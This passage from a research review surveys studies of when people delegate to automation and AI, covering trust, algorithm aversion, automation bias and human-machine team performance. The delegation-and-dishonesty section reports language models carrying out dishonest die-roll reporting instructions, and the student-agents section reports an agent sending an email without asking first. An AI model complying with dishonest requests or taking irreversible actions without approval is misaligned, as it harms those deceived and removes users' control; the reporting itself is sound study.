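| 4 | The system acts by itself | 12% |

About three-quarters of the choices left the decision with the driver. People chose having to approve an action about twice as often as being able to veto it, although the system does the same work in both cases. These choices are better evidence that people wanted final authority than the free-text answers are, because respondents could see the alternatives. The drop between approval and veto also falls at the point on Sheridan and Verplank's scale where people can no longer refuse by doing nothing.

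The preferred level varied widely by function. A weather update scored highest, at 2.77, followed by the ambient lighting at 2.48. Overtaking averaged 1.48, sending a text message 1.15, and starting a film 0.53. People generally chose higher levels for functions they rated as less dangerous, less potentially embarrassing and less intrusive on privacy. These risks can't be the whole explanation, though, because people wanted to give the car slightly more freedom to overtake than to change the song (1.11), even though overtaking is more dangerous. Perhaps people see little point in having a machine choose their music, or doubt that it can pick what they want to hear.

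Zepf and colleagues also tried to predict the preferred level from a function's characteristics. For functions that were not used to fit the model, the predicted order matched the real one fairly well, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.73. Predictions for individuals were barely better than those of a trivial rule. Differences between functions accounted for only 20 per cent of the variation in preferences, and differences between people for another 20 per cent. The remaining 60 per cent came from particular people's feelings about particular functions, and from noise. A carmaker could use such results to choose default settings, but would still have to let drivers change them.

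### Hypothetical answers, wording and causes

Almost none of these answers required respondents to give anything up. Wheeler and colleagues also asked what people would pay for an automated version of each task, and the tasks ranked differently by price. Travel, where people wanted the most automation, had a median one-off price of $5, the same as mental health, where they wanted the least. Work tasks ranked low for automation but had the highest median price, $15. People may find work tasks more valuable, or expect an employer to pay. The two questions, both hypothetical, gave different impressions of what people want, and the highest offer, $200,000, suggests that some respondents did not imagine actually paying.

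The wording of a survey question can shift opinion as much as the machine itself does. Galliott and Wyatt describe a 2016 American study in which Michael Horowitz found that 48 per cent of people opposed autonomous weapons. Opposition fell to 27 per cent when the description said that the weapons protected American soldiers and worked better than remotely operated ones. The two figures come from different questions, so neither is the "real" level of opposition, and people on either side of the debate can quote the one that suits them.

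In the nine-country survey, American respondents gave an average of 6.05 out of 7 to the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Yet they rated a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention at 4.31, slightly on the appropriate side of the scale. In Taiwan the two figures were 5.71 and 5.06. Some people must have agreed with the principle and still accepted the weapon. The survey described the weapon as a defence system and its targets as enemy units, which may have made respondents think more of a military threat than of a person dying. It is hard to say whether their answers about the principle or about the weapon better indicate what they would support in a war.

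The coefficients also don't establish causes. People who had already used AI for a task wanted 0.16 points more automation of it. Good experiences may have persuaded them, or they may have tried AI because they already liked the idea. Wanting an AI to take the lead is so similar to wanting automation that a link between the two explains little. Even the large coefficient for trust could partly reflect people saying they would delegate a task and then rating their trust to match.

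Finding no link can also be misleading. Wheeler and colleagues found no independent link between privacy concerns and automation, but they had held trust constant. Suppose a user learns that a budgeting agent sends bank records to advertisers, trusts it less, and therefore stops delegating. Privacy is the cause, but it would seem to make no difference among users with the same level of trust. The same could be true of a task's effect on other people. The in-car survey, which compared simple averages without such adjustments, did find a link between privacy and lower autonomy.

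Lushenko's officers are the exception because each was randomly assigned a system to read about, so the differences in their ratings show what raised or lowered their trust. But they still only gave ratings on a form, without time pressure, a tired crew or troops calling for help. To find out whether people act on such preferences, researchers have to let them delegate something and watch what they do.

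## Experiments on the choice to delegate

In experiments published in 1992 and 1994, the psychologists John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated plant that pasteurised orange juice. Operators could run each of the plant's two pumps and its heater automatically or by hand. This let the researchers compare what people said about a machine with how much they used it.

### Trust minus self-confidence

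Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) describe the first of these experiments in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. Participants completed 10 practice runs and 50 test runs over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each run. A pump malfunctioned on runs 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell steeply when it failed. Lee (1992) reports in his doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, that the effects of a fault were spread over several runs.

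Trust alone did not explain when people used the automatic controllers. In the next experiment, operators also rated their confidence in running the plant by hand, and they tended to use automatic control when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves. Lee's statistical model accounted for between 61 and 87 per cent of the variation in the use of the three controllers. Part of that close fit comes from the operator's previous use of the automation and personal bias for or against it, which the model also included.

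Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, later wrote the rule as a formula:

preference for automation = trust in the automation − confidence in oneself

In their model, trust moves only part of the way towards the machine's latest performance, and the operator changes mode only when the difference between trust and self-confidence passes a threshold. Suppose an operator rates trust at 8 out of 10 and self-confidence at a steady 6. After each run, trust moves halfway towards the machine's performance, which is 8 when it works and 0 when it fails. The operator switches when the difference favours the other mode by at least 1.5 points.

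| Run | Automation | Trust afterwards | Trust minus self-confidence | Choice for the next run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works | 8 | +2 | Automatic |
| 2 | Fails | 4 | −2 | Manual |
| 3 | Works | 6 | 0 | Manual |
| 4 | Works | 7 | +1 | Manual |
| 5 | Works | 7.5 | +1.5 | Automatic |

After one fault, the operator does three runs by hand, although the automation is working again throughout. An operator with a self-confidence of 3 whose trust fell to 4 after the same fault would keep using the automation, because trust would still be 1 point higher than self-confidence.

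The example assumes that the operator can see how well the automation would perform while it is switched off. Gao and Lee point out that this is often impossible. For instance, nobody can tell whether a photocopier's sorter works without using it. In their model, an operator who lacks this information can only drift back towards their first impression of the machine, so people who began with a poor opinion of it may never use it again.

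Gao and Lee tested the model against a later experiment with 24 people. The model explained 74 to 79 per cent of the variation in their use of automatic control, but the researchers had chosen some of its settings to fit the same data. The threshold mattered most, because simulated operators without one kept switching back and forth, whereas participants spent nearly all of a four-minute run in one mode.

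Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, found that operators took over by hand when the automation failed, but very few switched to automatic when disturbances ruined their manual control. Some carried on by hand until the plant failed catastrophically. The rule is symmetrical, so losing confidence in themselves should have pushed operators towards the machine as strongly as losing trust pushed them away. Effort does not explain why so few switched, because engaging the automation took no more keystrokes than a manual command. Yet the operators in Gao and Lee's data started out leaning towards automation. People may be more willing to hand over control at the start than to give it back once they have taken it.

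Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, tested the rule on about 150 undergraduates, who matched package codes on one half of a screen while a truck filled up on the other. Once the truck was full, they had three seconds to dispatch it. They tried the task with and without an alert that was right on 13 of 15 trucks, and twice chose whether to have it on. Those who never chose the alert had far more confidence in themselves than trust in it. The gap was smaller for those who chose it once and smallest for those who chose it both times. Trust alone was less informative, since it did not differ between those who chose the alert once and those who chose it twice. Across the earlier studies that Patton reviewed, trust had an average correlation of only about 0.15 with use, so it explained roughly 2 per cent of the variation in use.

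The rule was less accurate at predicting when people switch. Patton's participants rated their self-confidence about a point higher than their trust on average, yet they turned the alert on more than half the time. Perhaps they did so because the alert only gave advice. They still dispatched every truck themselves, so they gave up no control by turning it on. They also gave their ratings after choosing, and may have adjusted them to match their choices.

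Trust was an even weaker predictor of delegation among military pilots. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 US Army aviators handle four simulated tasks at once, any of which they could hand to automation. Over 68 five-minute trials, the aviators delegated resource management in 59 and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. Neither their general trust in technology nor their trust in this system predicted whether they delegated. They also used the automation about equally often when it was 70 per cent reliable and when it was 90 per cent reliable. The researchers did not measure self-confidence, so the rule could still hold if the aviators were more confident handling communications than tracking. With only 17 participants, the researchers could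 also have missed a weak link with trust.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Operators of the juice plant could change their minds on the next run, but participants in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, had to commit to a choice. In most of the experiments, they used details from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Some first saw a statistical model's predictions and how far off each one was. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's, usually their own.

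People who had watched the model make forecasts were much less willing to bet on it than people who had not, although it was more accurate than the human forecasters. Many of those who had watched it had seen it beat their own forecasts. Participants were put off much less by seeing a person make similar mistakes, perhaps partly because they thought people were better than models at learning from mistakes. Someone who expected a perfect model has reason to think less of it after an error, but not to choose a forecaster who makes more errors.

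In 2018 the same three researchers tested the effect of letting people adjust a model's forecasts slightly. Participants forecast school students' test-score percentiles and could rely on the model or use only their own judgement. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In a further experiment, participants were about as likely to choose the model when the limit was 2 percentiles as when it was 10. People apparently wanted some say in the result but cared little how much, rather like the potential operators of the underwater vehicle MUM.

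Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite attitude in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). In one experiment, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. All of them got the same advice, but some heard that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured how far each participant moved towards the advice. Someone who first guesses 70 kilograms, hears 80 and settles on 75 has moved halfway and scores 0.5. The average score was about 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people. Participants also gave algorithms more weight when forecasting romantic attraction and the popularity of songs.

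Several differences between the experiments may reconcile the results:

- Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were also much more willing to use the model before they had seen its errors.
- Moving partway towards advice leaves the decision with the person, while staking a bonus on a model's forecasts hands it over. Someone can give a machine's advice a lot of weight and still refuse to delegate.
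- In the weight experiment, the algorithm competed with other people, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues mostly had it compete with the participant. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms shrank when the alternative was the participant's own judgement.

All three differences fit the juice-plant rule. Seeing an error lowers trust, and self-confidence matters only if the person could do the task instead. Logg and colleagues also tested national security professionals, who gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. The rule would predict this if experience raised their confidence more than their skill at these forecasts. However, the rule doesn't explain why people accept a model so much more readily when they can adjust its forecasts by 2 percentiles, since the model still does nearly all the forecasting.

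### What people give up to keep control

An operator may keep a function because they expect to perform it better, or simply because they like deciding. Economists have tried to put a price on the second motive. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz did this in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014) by cancelling out the first:

1. One participant, the principal, could choose a project and decide how much effort to put into making it succeed, or leave both to another participant, the agent.
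2. The principal named the lowest effort by the agent at which they would hand over the decision. At exactly that point, keeping control and delegating should be equally attractive.
3. Each option then amounted to a gamble with known chances and payments. In a later part of the experiment, the principal put a price on both gambles, presented as plain lotteries with no decision attached.
4. If only the payments mattered, the two prices would be the same. Any extra value in the delegation lottery must be compensation for giving up the decision.

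On average, principals gave up control only when the agent offered them a lottery they valued about 17 per cent more than the lottery they got by keeping control.

David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler used a simpler method in *The Control Premium* (2014). Participants chose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and separately estimated each person's chance of doing so. Based on those estimates, participants would have maximised their expected earnings by betting on themselves in 56.4 per cent of decisions, but they did so in 64.9 per cent. The average participant was willing to give up between 8 and 15 per cent of expected earnings to stay in control.

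These amounts suggest how much better a machine might have to be before people hand over a task. Suppose a saver will give up 10 per cent to decide for themselves, and expects an investment program to earn €100. The saver keeps control if they expect to earn €92 alone, and delegates if they expect €88. A saver who expects €92 may be judging both the program and their own ability accurately, in which case better information would not change their choice.

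In both experiments, participants handed a decision to another person, so people might be more or less reluctant to hand one to a machine. The stakes were also small sums of the participants' own money, whereas a drone operator makes decisions about other people's lives. The operator may want to keep those decisions out of a sense of duty, which a quiz cannot measure, but may also want to be rid of them.

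### Delegating to escape blame

Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher showed in *Shifting the Blame* (2012) that people sometimes delegate because they expect others to object to the result. In groups of four, a decider could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 each to themselves and an assistant and 1 each to the other two. The decider could also let the assistant choose. Afterwards, one of the other two could give up some of their own points to take points away from the others.

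Deciders who chose the unequal split themselves were punished heavily. When they left the choice to the assistant, who then chose the same split, most of the punishment fell on the assistant. More than half of the deciders delegated when punishment was possible, compared with fewer than a fifth when it was not. Unlike the interviews with operators, the experiment did not depend on anyone admitting that they delegated to avoid blame.

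A machine can't lose points, so operators may be less able to shift blame onto it. In *The dynamics of trust* (2000), Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues compared human and machine partners in another simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants could hand a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator, but the same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. Lee and See report that trust was more strongly linked to delegation when the partner was a machine. With the supposed human, participants delegated more if they thought they themselves seemed untrustworthy. One explanation is that operators felt they shared responsibility with a human partner but kept all of it when the partner was a machine. Operators who think this way have less to gain from delegating to a machine, whether or not a responsibility gap really exists.

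### Delegation and dishonesty

A machine can help people get a dishonest result without telling a lie themselves. Nils Köbis and colleagues demonstrated this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). In their main task, participants earned more money for reporting higher die rolls, so someone who rolled a 2 could earn more by reporting a 6. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine report them and instructed it in one of three ways.

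| Who reported, and on what instructions | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant reported the rolls | About 95% |
| The machine followed explicit rules, such as "if the roll is 2, report 2" | About 75% |
| The machine learned from example data that the participant picked | About half |
| The machine pursued a goal that the participant set between accuracy and profit | 12–16% |

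Participants cheated more when they could be less precise about what the machine should do. Writing "if the roll is 2, report 6" is plainly an instruction to lie, whereas someone who moves a dial towards profit can tell themselves that they only expressed a preference. Some dial users may not have been sure that the machine would misreport the rolls, so the lowest figure could include people who did not fully intend to cheat.

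The pattern was the same whether participants had to delegate or could choose to, so dishonest people being more eager to use the machine can't fully explain it. How people gave instructions seems to have changed what they were willing to ask for. This matters for AI agents because their users mostly state goals and rarely write rules.

In further experiments, participants wrote plain-language instructions for either language models or human helpers. They did not consistently ask the models for more cheating than they asked of people, but the models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often. A task-specific prohibition reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The models tested are now several generations old, so newer ones may comply at different rates. The effect of the dial is likely to last longer because it comes from the users.

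### Students and AI agents

AI agents let researchers watch people choose between doing ordinary computer work and delegating it. For *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) built a website-management program with a chat assistant that could do anything the user could do by clicking. Seventy-three students completed 16 tasks that each involved creating, reading, updating or deleting something. The results on delegation come from the 50 students who had the assistant, of whom 25 could use it as they liked and 25 were told to use it as much as possible. The other 23 worked without it.

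Dizon and colleagues expected students to use the assistant less for riskier operations. But students averaged 0.39 messages per task for deleting, the most destructive operation, and about the same for reading. They averaged 0.35 for creating and 0.25 for updating. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.086), and the researchers call the result inconclusive. Message counts are also a crude measure, because a student who checks what the assistant is about to delete may send more messages than one who makes a careless request. The students were also working on a practice website, where they lost nothing if they deleted the wrong post.

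The differences between students were much clearer, accounting for about half of the variation in use of the assistant. Even among students told to rely on it, some used it for many tasks and others hardly ever, and the instructions raised average use only modestly. Dizon and colleagues suspect that a lasting disposition to trust machines explains the differences, but they did not measure trust. Self-confidence could also explain them, since a student who finds the menus easy has little reason to ask for help. As with the in-car agent in Zepf and colleagues' survey, a single default would suit many users badly.

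In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students how they felt after an agent had acted for them. Each student used OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files and send messages, for five tasks: finding a payment deadline, emailing a professor, comparing internships, planning a schedule, and checking an assignment before submission. They then rated each task from 1 to 5.

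Students trusted the agent least on the email task, where trust averaged 3.10, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 on the others. They also most wanted the agent to ask before acting on that task, with an average rating of 4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 elsewhere. All 20 students remarked that the agent had sent the email without asking. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, in which users accept the quality of the work but regret that the agent acted without their authorisation. A milder form appeared when the agent saved a schedule as a file without mentioning it, which surprised eight students.

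The task, however, was to draft and send the email. One student acknowledged this but still thought the agent should have paused for review before sending. People may hand over a whole task in one sentence and still assume they will approve its last step. This supports the idea of bounded autonomy better than most answers in the survey of everyday tasks, where few people mentioned approval without prompting. But the email also had the lowest rating for success (3.70, against at least 4.30 for the others), so some of the dissatisfaction may have been with the email itself.

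Pochampally and colleagues argue that students reacted this way because nobody can unsend an email and another person sees it. They say high stakes alone don't explain the reaction, because students were relaxed about the assignment check, which the researchers had classed as the riskiest task. In that task, however, the agent only identified the right file and did not submit it. The comparison shows that students wanted more control over an action than over advice, but it can't separate the effect of irreversibility from that of visibility to others.

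Dizon and colleagues recorded whether students chose to delegate deletions, while Pochampally and colleagues recorded how students felt about a task they had been assigned. The two groups' apparent disagreement about risk may therefore not be a real one. Pochampally and colleagues' students had to delegate the email, so it is unknown how many would have written it themselves. Dizon and colleagues did not ask whether students regretted delegating the deletions. An experiment that let students choose whether to delegate, used their real accounts and asked about regret a day later could show whether people who dislike an unapproved action delegate less the next time.

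## Experiments on performance under automation

Delegating a task to a machine can improve or worsen the results, depending largely on how good the machine is and how delegation affects the person who has to step in when it fails. Experimenters can study both factors in a simulator, where they can make the machine fail on purpose.

### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why stepping in is so hard. She was a psychologist at University College London who studied how people control industrial plants. In her account, designers who regard operators as unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the operators with whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operators then mostly watch the machine and take over when it fails. Several things make this difficult:

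1. The machine runs the plant in normal conditions, so the operators lose practice. A practised operator brings the plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while someone out of practice overshoots and sends it swinging round the target.
2. The operators also lose track of what the plant is doing. People who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it.
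3. When the machine fails, something unusual has probably gone wrong. The operators then need more skill than on a normal day, and they have less.
4. Their clumsy corrections create more work, and they can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own last adjustment.

Operators also have trouble monitoring automatic systems. People can pay close attention to a display for only about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it, so an alarm has to monitor the system, and someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic controls can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control. If engineers installed the machine because it makes better decisions than the operators, the operators will have trouble judging its decisions.

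Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to keep the operators from switching the process to manual. She connected this with the value people place on skill, since operators who keep their skills know they can take over if they have to. In a log, switching to manual would look like simple distrust of the machine.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise in a simulator, although a simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. She thought only an automatic response would work for failures that develop within seconds, and the designers of Auto-GCAS later took this approach for fighter aircraft. Her final irony was that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

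### Gains in routine work, losses after failures

If Bainbridge was right, more automation should improve performance while the automation works and worsen it when the automation fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA means "degree of automation"), call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is a meta-analysis that Onnasch, Wickens and two others published in 2014, covering 18 experiments.

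Each experiment compared at least two systems. A system counted as more automated if the machine had more authority at one of the four stages of a task (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting), or if it also took over a later stage. The researchers ranked the systems in each experiment by automation and by results, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. The score ranges from +1, when more automation always went with a higher result, to −1, when it always went with a lower one.

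| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when people take over after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The gain in routine performance is the best supported of these results. The drop in situation awareness was barely statistically significant, and the drop in workload narrowly missed significance. Because the method used ranks, the figures show how consistently results moved in one direction, but not how far.

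The trade-off was steepest where automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose the action. Across the six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. A likely reason is that people who have to choose an action think the situation through, so they are better prepared when the machine fails. But the −0.90 is much less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same group of researchers in Berlin.

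Automation can be a good choice even when it involves a trade-off. Suppose a machine handles 1,000 cases and breaks down in 10 of them. With a version that only analyses the data, operators make 20 errors in the routine cases and 2 in the breakdowns. With a version that also picks the action, they make 5 errors in the routine cases and 7 in the breakdowns. They make 12 errors in total with the more automated version, compared with 22 with the other. But the more automated version is the worse choice if an error during a breakdown does more than three times as much harm as a routine one, which is more plausible in a nuclear plant than in an accounts department.

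### The dispute over professional operators

The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same effect among licensed nuclear operators, who worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale control room simulator with different degrees of computer support. Situation awareness was better with more automation, the opposite of the prediction. Workload did not fall as expected, and the crews handled failures no worse.

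Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested the effect:

- The failure was a valve in the plant that did not close, while the computer system went on working. A system that helps people manage faults could well make them better at dealing with a stuck valve.
- Jamieson and Skraaning did not measure routine performance, so half of the trade-off was missing.
- To measure awareness, they asked operators which readings were important. Someone can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
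- There were only eight crews in each group, which may be too few to detect a real difference.
- The operators' own ratings did fit the trade-off, since they reported feeling more "out of the loop" with more automation.

The objection about the valve is the most serious, but it depends on what counts as a failure of automation. In a 2024 paper, Skraaning and Jamieson pointed out that automation often works as designed but still causes trouble because something it relies on has failed. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, for example, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down. In most laboratory experiments, the automation instead stops or gives a wrong answer for no apparent reason. The nuclear experiment fits neither type exactly, because the computer system did not mislead the crews.

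Researchers also disagree, more fundamentally, about method. Jamieson and Skraaning hold that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones because their behaviour is essentially unpredictable. On that view, more experiments on simple tasks would reveal little about a control room, but generalising from a nuclear control room to a cockpit is also risky. The nuclear results are a good reason to doubt that the trade-off occurs everywhere, but they are too weak to establish that it doesn't affect professionals.

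### Automation bias

A breakdown is easy to notice, but a confident wrong answer from a machine may not be. Automation bias leads to errors of omission and errors of commission. In an error of omission, the operator misses something because the machine did not flag it, such as a missile launcher that the drone's software failed to mark. In an error of commission, the operator acts on the machine's wrong answer, for example by attacking a milk tanker that the software labelled a launcher.

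Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) studied how automation bias varies with people's knowledge of AI. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. After giving an initial answer, many participants saw a suggestion they could accept or ignore. The researchers varied whether the suggestion came from a person or an AI system, and whether they described the adviser as highly competent or less so. They counted switching to the AI's wrong answer as automation bias and rejecting its correct answer as algorithm aversion.

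People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those with the most knowledge. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Task difficulty and how the adviser was described also mattered.

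If a little knowledge causes the bias, a one-hour introduction to a new targeting system might be worse than no training. But the researchers did not assign people's knowledge at random, so those who knew a little may have differed in other ways, such as enthusiasm for technology. The participants were also members of the public, who had no training in the task and would not have to answer for a mistake.

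Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, had 14 military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience use an F-16 simulator to direct four drones against enemy air defences. A tablet showed the system's confidence that each signal came from a real target and not a decoy, and participants could check the individual drones' sensor data. When the recommendations were bad, participants followed them less often, so they had noticed that something was wrong, but their accuracy still fell. Trust averaged 3.82 out of 5 in missions with mostly good recommendations and 2.37 in the others.

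Scielzo and Lin, who work for the training company CAE, also concluded that the first few recommendations set the level of trust for a whole mission. That is plausible, but the paper is inconsistent about which mission had only bad recommendations and which one started well, so the finding needs to be replicated. Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right, whereas an operator in a real war may never find out what was in the vehicle.

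### When people and machines do better together

The usual reason for keeping a person involved is that human and machine will catch each other's mistakes. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested this in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

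Whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone depended on which of them was better at the task. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In both experiments, a person made the final decision and had to judge when to follow the AI. People who are good at a task are probably also better at noticing when the AI is wrong, whereas someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling the AI.

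Combinations of people and AI also tended to lose accuracy in tasks that required a decision. They seemed to gain in tasks that required creating something, such as a text, but only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks, and the gain could have been due to chance. Explaining the AI's answer or displaying its confidence made no clear difference.

Nearly all of these experiments used AI systems much weaker than today's. In a newer one, Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,300 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems and asked them what was wrong and where to seek help. On their own, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Part of the trouble was that users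 left out important symptoms that a doctor would have asked about.

As models improve, they will outperform people at more tasks. If the pattern in the meta-analysis holds, adding human judgement will then lower accuracy more often, unless the person contributes something the model lacks, such as being able to see the patient. There can still be reasons other than accuracy to have a person decide, such as accountability.

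### Robots searching with and without an operator

Few researchers have compared a supervised machine with an unsupervised one outside a laboratory. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) does so with a team of search robots built for the Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The robots explore an unknown area, map it, and look for objects such as helmets, ropes and a dummy survivor.

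The study covers 16 missions. Four were earlier hour-long runs in caves, in which operators drove the robots by hand less than 4 per cent of the time. That made the researchers wonder whether the robots needed an operator at all. They then ran 12 half-hour missions on an outdoor course with three or four robots and 16 hidden objects. Two expert operators, each with about 100 hours of experience, took turns. In half of these outdoor missions, the operator could redirect the robots or drive them. In the other half, the robots chose their own routes and the operator only confirmed the objects they reported. Safety staff could stop a robot in either case.

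| Course and pair of missions | Objects found with an operator directing | Objects found by robots choosing their own routes |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first pair | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second pair | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first pair | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second pair | 14 | 14, and 2 more after time ran out |
| Course 3, first pair | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second pair | 16 | 16 |

Robinson and colleagues report that 90 of 96 objects were found with an operator and 81 without, a count that apparently includes the two late finds. Most of the gap comes from a single pair of missions, in which a newly added obstacle left a narrow gap that the robots could not get past on their own. Without that pair, the totals are 76 with an operator and 72 without. The operator therefore added little on ordinary runs but helped a great deal when the robots got stuck.

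Operators found missions more demanding when they directed the robots, and they took longer to deal with the robots' reports. On average, they looked at an image 1 minute 43 seconds after a robot detected an object, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they were not directing. The extra delay could matter to an injured survivor. Safety staff had to stop robots twice in the directed missions and three times in the others, too few stops to show a difference.

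The order of the missions complicates the comparison. Each operator first directed the robots and then watched them search the same course without direction, so the operator already knew many of the objects when confirming reports in the second mission. "Full autonomy" here refers only to where the robots went. A person still checked what they found, which the researchers considered essential because the robots' detectors raised so many false alarms.

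Operators said they intervened to save time, to send robots to promising areas, and to get them through tight spaces. One admitted he intervened more on a day when he was in a bad mood. In a separate cave run, operators who lacked confidence in the robots took manual control, and the robots rolled over and were damaged. After watching the robots work alone, the operators said they trusted them more and would intervene less.

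The operators wanted to intervene only when robots were stuck, heading into danger or wasting time. The missions suggest that intervention helps in these cases, so this preference is compatible with the result that robots found more when an operator directed them. Nobody measured how often the operators intervened afterwards, so it is unknown whether they kept to this. Watching the machine work alone may be an easy way to calibrate trust, provided that the operator also sees it fail.

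### Pilots who supervise while doing something else

A pilot who delegates the flying is usually given other work, and then has to divide attention between that work and the machine. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* compared manual control with partial and full automation. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, but the pilot decided when to release the weapon. People made fewer tracking errors with either kind of automation than with manual control, but they responded faster in a separate monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. This fits the idea that choosing an action keeps people alert, and gives a practical reason, apart from any moral one, to leave the final step to the pilot.

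Another option is to help pilots direct their attention. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) tested this in real flight. Participants worked on combat tasks during live manoeuvres while software appeared to fly the aircraft, and the researchers tracked where they looked. Participants performed better, reported more trust and had a lower workload when a system guided their attention between the autopilot and their other tasks. Higher trust is an improvement only if the autopilot is reliable enough to justify it, so the more important test is whether this help also lets pilots notice the autopilot's mistakes sooner.

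When an operator supervises several machines, one bad machine might make the operator distrust them all, a "pull-down effect" that laboratory studies had found. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment by Joseph Lyons and colleagues in which 13 experienced fighter pilots in a simulator watched four drones for errors and chose one to attack a ground target. In four of the six scenarios, one drone was unreliable. This increased the pilots' workload but did not significantly reduce their trust in the other three drones. The pilots could apparently judge each drone separately, as an operator must to delegate well. However, with so few pilots, the experiment could have missed a small drop in trust.

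In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings on drivers' workload as mixed. Some studies found that partly automated driving left drivers with an unsuitable workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

### From students and simulators to the field

Researchers often use students because experts are scarce. According to *Novices as models of expert operators*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had college students stand in for trained operators for this reason. It ran three large experiments with novices on common control-room tasks, then repeated the work with formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator. The NRC reports that the repeat further validated the findings. Students can therefore be adequate substitutes for some questions, such as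 which kind of task is more demanding.

Students are less suitable for studying trust and taking over from a machine. Experts learn when a machine is likely to fail, for example in fog or near tall buildings, and can watch it more closely then. In most experiments the failures are random, so participants can't learn to predict them. The fighter pilots may have drawn on such experience to tell a bad drone from good ones, and students' results could make experts look more gullible than they are.

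Simulators may have the opposite bias and make supervision look easier than it is. Participants know that researchers are watching and that something will probably go wrong within the hour. The machine often fails several times in one session, and people who miss the first failure tend to catch the later ones. An operator in the field may wait months for a first failure. Sessions are also too short to test Bainbridge's argument that operators lose skills they stop using. Testing it would require following operators for years after they stop doing the task by hand and comparing them with colleagues who kept practising.

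## Deployed systems: air defence, drones in Ukraine and AI agents

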